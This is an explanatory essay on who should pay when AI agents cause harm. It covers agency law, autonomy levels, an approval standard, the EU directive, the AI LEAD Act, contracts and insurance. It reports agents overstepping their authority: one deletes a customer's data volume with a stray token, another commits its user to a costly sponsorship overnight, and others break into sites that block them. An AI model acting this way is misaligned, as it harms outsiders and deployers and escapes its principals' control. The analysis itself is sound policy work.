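The institute's bill is meant to limit the burden on developers. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of its model for five years after release, but only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable". That condition makes the rule less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, because the parties would argue about what the developer could have foreseen. The five-year limit should help insurers set premiums. It is somewhat arbitrary, since a model can still be dangerous after five years, although by then an attacker could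 probably find a better one.

I think the bill is right to reserve this liability for catastrophes. Before publishing a model, a developer can reasonably ask whether it could help someone disable a power grid, but the developer can't foresee every altered version that might damage a wholesaler's server. The person who altered the model is a better defendant for that loss. But the wholesaler may recover nothing if that person is anonymous or has no money.

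### How developers do on the five tests

A developer's score depends heavily on who runs the model.

| Test | Developer runs its own agents | Customers use the model through the developer | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the action in time | Yes, if it is watching | Partly, through the model's output | No |
| Can stop it | Yes, unless the agents escape its controls | Partly, by blocking output or suspending the customer | No, except through training before release |
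| Can tell harmful from harmless | Usually, because it set the task | Poorly for one command, better for habits across many customers | Only for general habits, before release |
| Is hard to bypass | Yes, if the test environment holds | No, a customer can choose another model | No, users can remove the safeguards |
| Has reason to act and means to pay | Often ample money, but the legal duty is still in dispute | Often ample money, with contracts that limit claims by customers | Varies, since a small laboratory may have little money |

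OpenAI should have passed the first four tests in July, because it set the task, ran the agents and controlled the environment, and no customer could take the agents elsewhere. Its failure shows that the ability to see and stop an action is of little use if nobody is monitoring the agents. California's suit is mainly about whether the law gave OpenAI enough reason to monitor them.

When customers run a model, its developer is poorly placed to judge individual actions. It might see the command that damaged the wholesaler's server, but it would often need the marketing firm's instructions to know that anything was wrong. It is much better placed to notice that agents from 50 customers have started breaking into sites that block them, and to correct the model for all of them. A legal duty to look for such patterns would suit developers better than a duty to approve every command. That duty would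 not protect the first few victims, who would still need compensation.

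## Dividing responsibility among several companies

The simplest way to compensate the victims of an agent's mistake is to make the deployer pay. The deployer chose the agent, gave it access and expected to profit from its work. Victims can also often identify the deployer, because the harmful email or order carries the deployer's name.

### The case for making the deployer pay

The oldest support for this rule comes from agency law, which applies when one person (the agent) does work on behalf of another who delegated it (the principal). If a shop's buyer is authorized to order 500 coats and does so, the shop must pay for them even if its owner dislikes them. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how well this law fits AI, points out that one of the law's main purposes is to protect outsiders who deal with an agent. The coat maker doesn't have to investigate what the owner privately told the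 buyer.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong when people delegate work to software. In one example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying whether it must report back or may delegate to other agents. Those questions also arise with human agents, and the law has long dealt with them. But Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on software that acts at superhuman speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. If nobody can discipline the agent, the law has to discipline a person or company instead, and the deployer is the closest to the agent.

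Negligence law can lead to the same defendant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars and the decision does not bind other courts, but the tribunal needed no new law to reach it. This fits the view of Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, that tort law needs to be adjusted for AI rather than replaced. Herbosch points out that courts already decide malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure how the patient would have fared with better treatment, in response to the many scholars who argue that AI is too unpredictable for courts to trace what caused a harm.

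He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the owner of a self-driving car, from people who have no say, such as a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling her. The deployer of an agent belongs to the first group, and most of the outsiders the agent can harm belong to the second.

Making deployers pay for their agents' mistakes gives them a reason to check the agents' work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

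### Software is not an agent in the legal sense

Desai and Riedl nevertheless oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, because it influences human agents through incentives and penalties that don't work on software. They instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and they expect much of the solution to come from the interfaces through which software acts. The PocketOS deletion supports their view, since a narrower token would have enforced the limit better than any legal duty. But the engineering does not settle which company should pay when nobody offers or chooses such a token.

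*Agents Aren't Agents* raises a different objection, that AI agents lack the undivided loyalty a human agent normally owes to one principal. An AI agent follows rules from the user, the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the company that built the product. When those rules conflict, the companies' safety rules usually override the user's instructions. Because the software is also not a legal person, the paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. In the paper's example, an imaginary literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers, and an author who signs up has hired LitAI rather than its software.

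Under this argument, the victim can sue both the service provider and its customer. In ordinary agency law, an agent who wrongs an outsider is personally liable even if she acted within her authority, and her principal may be liable as well. If the service provider takes the agent's place, its customer's liability should not excuse it.

### Deployers that can't see the danger or can't pay

A rule that holds only the deployer responsible works badly when the deployer had no practical way to discover the danger. PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, and making PocketOS pay for everything would have given Railway no legal reason to change its tokens or delay deletions. The rule also fails when the deployer has no money to pay for the harm.

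A deployer's ignorance of a danger and its inability to pay need different remedies. A deployer that couldn't have known about the danger should arguably owe less, and a company that could have known should owe more. A deployer that was careless but has no money should still owe its full share, but the victim needs somebody else to collect from, even if nobody else was more to blame.

### Liability by degree of autonomy

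Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes dividing liability according to how much the agent decides for itself, an idea adapted from Britain's rules for driverless cars. The brief sorts agents into five levels, from simple (level 1) to fully autonomous (level 5). An agent's level depends on how wide a range of tasks it handles, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how freely it can access outside systems.

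At the lower levels, the user would remain mostly responsible. At level 5, where an agent pursues open-ended goals with little oversight, more of the liability would fall on developers, and strict liability might be suitable. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but the main text still treats users of level 3 agents as "in charge" and places the shift at levels 4 and 5. This leaves it unclear how a court following the brief would treat a company that sells a level 3 agent.

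Linking liability to control could encourage better products. If level 5 agents carried more liability, a developer might prefer to sell an agent that asks for approval before making a payment. But Interface warns that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expect to be "off the hook". Users of AI agents also lack the assurance that British drivers get from a regulator's approval of the car. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully.

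The levels would be hard to apply to products whose autonomy the user can change. A coding agent that asks before every command becomes far more autonomous when the user clicks "don't ask again". If that click moved liability to the developer, users could escape responsibility by turning off their own protection. The classification also covers only users and developers, though "developers" includes everyone who shapes what the agent can do. A cloud host that only receives the agent's commands is in neither group, so the levels are little help in deciding what Railway should have owed.

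### Whether the agent asked before a consequential step

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) focuses on the particular action that caused the harm instead of the agent's general level of autonomy. In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

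Schneier would treat this agent like an employee. Yao compares it to an independent contractor, such as a builder who decides how to carry out the work. Unlike an employer, someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman set a goal but did not control the steps, so Yao would not automatically hold him responsible for the sponsorship. The two analogies can lead to opposite results on the same facts, and neither fits completely. Because a victim can't sue software as they could a human contractor, Yao looks to the companies that built the agent or gave it the ability to make such commitments.

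Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard describes what those companies would have to do to show reasonable care. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get a person's agreement before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders, involve significant money or have legal consequences. The agent must also show how certain it is of its advice, check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. Coding agents already ask before running risky commands, but Yao notes that they look for technical dangers. They might not ask before signing a contract or publishing an accusation.

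Yao would use the records to classify the harmful step. If a chain of steps connects it to the user's goal, the agent chose an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job. If not, the agent was pursuing its own goal. Yao compares that to an employee who leaves work to run a personal errand, for which the employer isn't liable. In that case, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

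The PocketOS agent deleted the volume while trying to fix a mismatched credential, so it was probably still doing its job. A court would then ask whether the product requested approval first. If PocketOS had knowingly turned on automatic execution, its share of the blame would rise. But Yao would not treat that choice as permission for everything. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies by itself has not agreed to let it invent allegations about a stranger.

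This standard is easier for a court to check than an autonomy level, because a judge can see whether a confirmation step existed. But if every message to an outsider counts as affecting a third party, a firm whose agent sends outsiders 500 emails a day would have to approve each one. People who face that many requests will approve nearly all of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Yao accepts that users may get used to the prompts and that nobody has tested the standard against actual behaviour. Courts should probably give a company little credit for confirmations so frequent that nobody reads them.

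The companies most likely to face a claim also control the records. If a company's records are missing or incomplete, Yao would let courts assume that the missing information would have hurt its case, which should discourage poor record-keeping.

### One $1 million loss under three rules

When several companies contribute to a harm, courts can usually assign each a percentage of the fault. The law then determines how much the victim may collect from each company. Under a fault-share rule, each owes only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company must recover the others' shares itself.

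Suppose an agent deletes records belonging to one of its deployer's customers, and the customer loses $1 million. A court puts 40% of the fault on the deployer, for leaving a powerful access token where the agent could find it. It puts another 40% on the tool provider, a cloud host that erased the records with no waiting period, and 20% on the developer, whose tests had shown that the model sometimes deleted things recklessly. The deployer has only $100,000, but the other two can pay whatever they owe.

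| | Deployer only | Fault shares | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tool provider pays | $0 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer pays | $0 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| **Victim recovers** | **$100,000** | **$700,000** | **$1,000,000** |

With fault shares, the deployer owes $400,000 but pays only $100,000, and the victim bears the other $300,000. With joint liability, the other defendants bear that $300,000. The table assumes the court divides it in proportion to their fault, so the tool provider covers $200,000 and the developer $100,000.

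Not every court would do that. If the victim sued only the developer and collected the full $1 million, the developer might recover $400,000 from the tool provider and $100,000 from the deployer. It would then bear $500,000, half of the loss, despite having only 20% of the fault. Many US states have limited joint liability because of such results. In some of them, it applies only to a defendant with at least half of the fault. None of these three companies has that much, so the victim would recover $700,000.

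The rules also affect whether anyone prevents the loss. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1% a year, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The tool provider could prevent it by delaying deletions, which would cost $5,000 a year.

| Expected payment per year | Deployer only | Fault shares | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tool provider | $0 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
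| Developer | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

The delay is worth adding because it costs half as much as the harm it prevents. Under the deployer-only rule, the tool provider saves nothing by adding it, and under fault shares it would spend $5,000 to save $4,000. Only joint liability gives the tool provider a financial reason to add the delay on its own. Under fault shares, the developer could contribute $1,500 toward the delay, which would leave both companies better off, but a model developer and a cloud host may never have dealt with each other.

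Changing the rule doesn't change the deployer's incentives. The deployer can't lose more than $100,000, so it expects to pay $1,000 a year in every column. It would not spend $2,000 a year on a separate backup just to avoid liability, even though the backup would protect its customer from a $1 million loss. A developer-only rule would also compensate the victim in full, but it would give neither the deployer nor the tool provider a legal reason to take care.

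Joint liability also burdens honest small businesses. A cloud host that may have to cover its customers' shares of the damages will be warier of customers with little money. It might charge them more, restrict what their agents can do or ask for proof of insurance. Some of that caution is useful, but a careful start-up might lose access simply because it is poor.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

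The EU has chosen joint liability for defective products. Its new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states had two years to write them into national law. The rules cover software on the customer's device and in the cloud, but not free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

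A company that sells somebody else's product under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, without proof of fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own name. The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the manufacturer built the component into the product or agreed to its connection. So if a company builds a home assistant on a defective model from another developer, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market is also liable as its manufacturer.

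A victim should always have somebody in the EU to claim against, EUbusiness reports. If the manufacturer is abroad, she can turn to its importer or authorised representative. If she can't find any of them, she can ask the distributor to identify one, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't within a month. An online platform can also be liable, but only if it presents the product so that an ordinary consumer would think the platform was the seller. This covers a site that sells defective agents, but not a marketplace where somebody's agent merely shops.

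The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim shows that the claim is plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Because an agent's records are usually on a company's own servers, the disclosure rule may help victims more than not having to prove fault.

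But the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) leaves out most of the losses that office agents cause. It covers damage suffered by "natural persons", which means human beings and not companies, and its protection for lost data excludes data used for professional purposes. A woman whose agent erases her family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but PocketOS and the rental firms could not claim for their bookings. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the extra $600 someone pays when an agent books a $900 hotel room instead of a $300 one.

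Tool providers will often fall outside it as well. A cloud host's service might count as a component if the agent's manufacturer had arranged the connection, but probably not if the agent reached the host's interface with a stray token.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps this left and the case for reviving the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That comparison fits physical injuries, which the new directive already covers, so a revived law would matter more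 for the businesses and financial losses that the new directive leaves out.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, covers more kinds of harm, including financial and reputational injury, so the $900 hotel room and the defamatory email could both qualify. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

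A developer would be liable if the victim proved any one of the following:

- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- failure to live up to a specific promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care

To prove that a design was defective, the victim would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of the design, so a developer couldn't argue that a model's surprising action wasn't part of the design.

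The bill would treat deployers much more leniently, making them liable like developers only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Using the system as the developer intended would count as neither. In the $1 million example, the deployer carelessly left a token within the agent's reach, which is probably not intentional misuse. If the developer was in court and could pay, the judge would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request. The deployer might still be liable under state negligence law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

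If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, however, the victim could recover from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed, and the deployer could then seek repayment from the developer. This could work well if a hospital chain deployed a foreign company's model, since the chain could pay and had chosen the supplier. It would help the victim little if the deployer had only $100,000. The deployer's right to repayment would also be worth least when the developer was bankrupt. To make foreign developers easier to sue, the bill would require them to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers.

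When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, the bill says they "may be held jointly and severally liable", but then limits each to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The limit seems to cancel the joint liability, which normally means that a defendant may have to pay more than its own portion. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions joint liability but not the limit. If the same wording applied to the three companies in the example, $300,000 would depend on which reading a court adopted.

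The bill also leaves unclear whether businesses could sue. It provides for liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may bring a case includes only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. Congress would need to correct this if it wants to help companies like the car rental firms. The bill also defines an AI system so broadly that it might include a tool provider's ordinary software, if that software helps carry out actions. A cloud host could then be the "developer" of its own deletion command, which the sponsors may not have intended.

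### Contracts that pass liability downstream

Suppliers often try to settle these questions in their contracts. Some, including Cursor and Railway, cap what the customer can recover from them. An indemnity goes further, since the customer promises to repay the supplier if an outsider sues. Interface says businesses at the end of the chain often bear an unfair share of the burden because they have little bargaining power. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from their own AI agents.

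Passing liability down to a customer can make sense if the customer is better able to prevent the harm. A business that insists on giving its agent full access to its accounts should not be able to make its bank pay for the resulting losses. But an indemnity is worth little if the company that gave it can't pay. Suppose the deployer in the $1 million example had promised to repay the tool provider for any claim. The victim could still collect in full under joint liability. The deployer would owe the tool provider up to $600,000, but its $100,000 would already be gone. The clause would do little to reduce the tool provider's costs and might put the deployer out of business.

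A tool provider could use the same clause against a large deployer, such as a bank that builds its own agent, to recover everything it paid. The provider would again have little reason to add the delay. So even if the law divides fault fairly, the companies may undo that division by contract.

The EU directive forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to the injured person. It mostly leaves them free to decide among themselves who finally pays, and it expressly lets a manufacturer agree not to recover a share of the compensation from a small software supplier. The AI LEAD Act would go further by making some terms between developers and deployers unenforceable. A developer's contract could not waive the deployer's rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability for harm the product causes. Lawyers would argue about what counts as unreasonable. A cap of six months'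 fees looks unreasonable beside a $1 million loss, while a cap of $5 million might not. The bill might not affect a cloud host's contract unless the host counted as a developer.

### What insurance can and can't do

If the deployer in the example had $1 million of insurance, the victim could recover everything even under the deployer-only rule. But the deployer has little reason to buy it. A fair premium would be about $10,000 a year before the insurer's costs, while the deployer's expected loss without insurance is only $1,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it has. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, or a cloud host could require it from customers who let agents delete data.

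Compulsory insurance would also improve the deployer's incentives. If the insurer charged $10,000 less to customers of a host that delayed deletions, the deployer would be willing to pay that host an extra $5,000. The host would then add the delay even if it had no liability itself. This works only if insurers can tell safe hosts from unsafe ones. Yao suggests that insurers could set prices based on agents' records and safeguards, with lower premiums for systems that ask for approval before high-risk actions.

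In January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for American insurers, gave insurers the option to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Today's agents run on generative models, so if a firm's insurer adopted the exclusion, its ordinary policy might no longer cover harm caused by its agents. In March, HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses, which Yao cites as evidence that specialised cover is arriving.

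A deployer may need several kinds of policy, because different lines of insurance cover different mistakes. Yao expects product liability insurance to apply when an agent chooses a harmful way of doing its job, and professional liability insurance to apply when someone relies on its bad advice. An agent that abandons its task might need special AI cover. This split could leave a victim waiting while two insurers argue about what the agent was trying to do. Interface prefers a system like Britain's for driverless cars, in which the insurer pays first.
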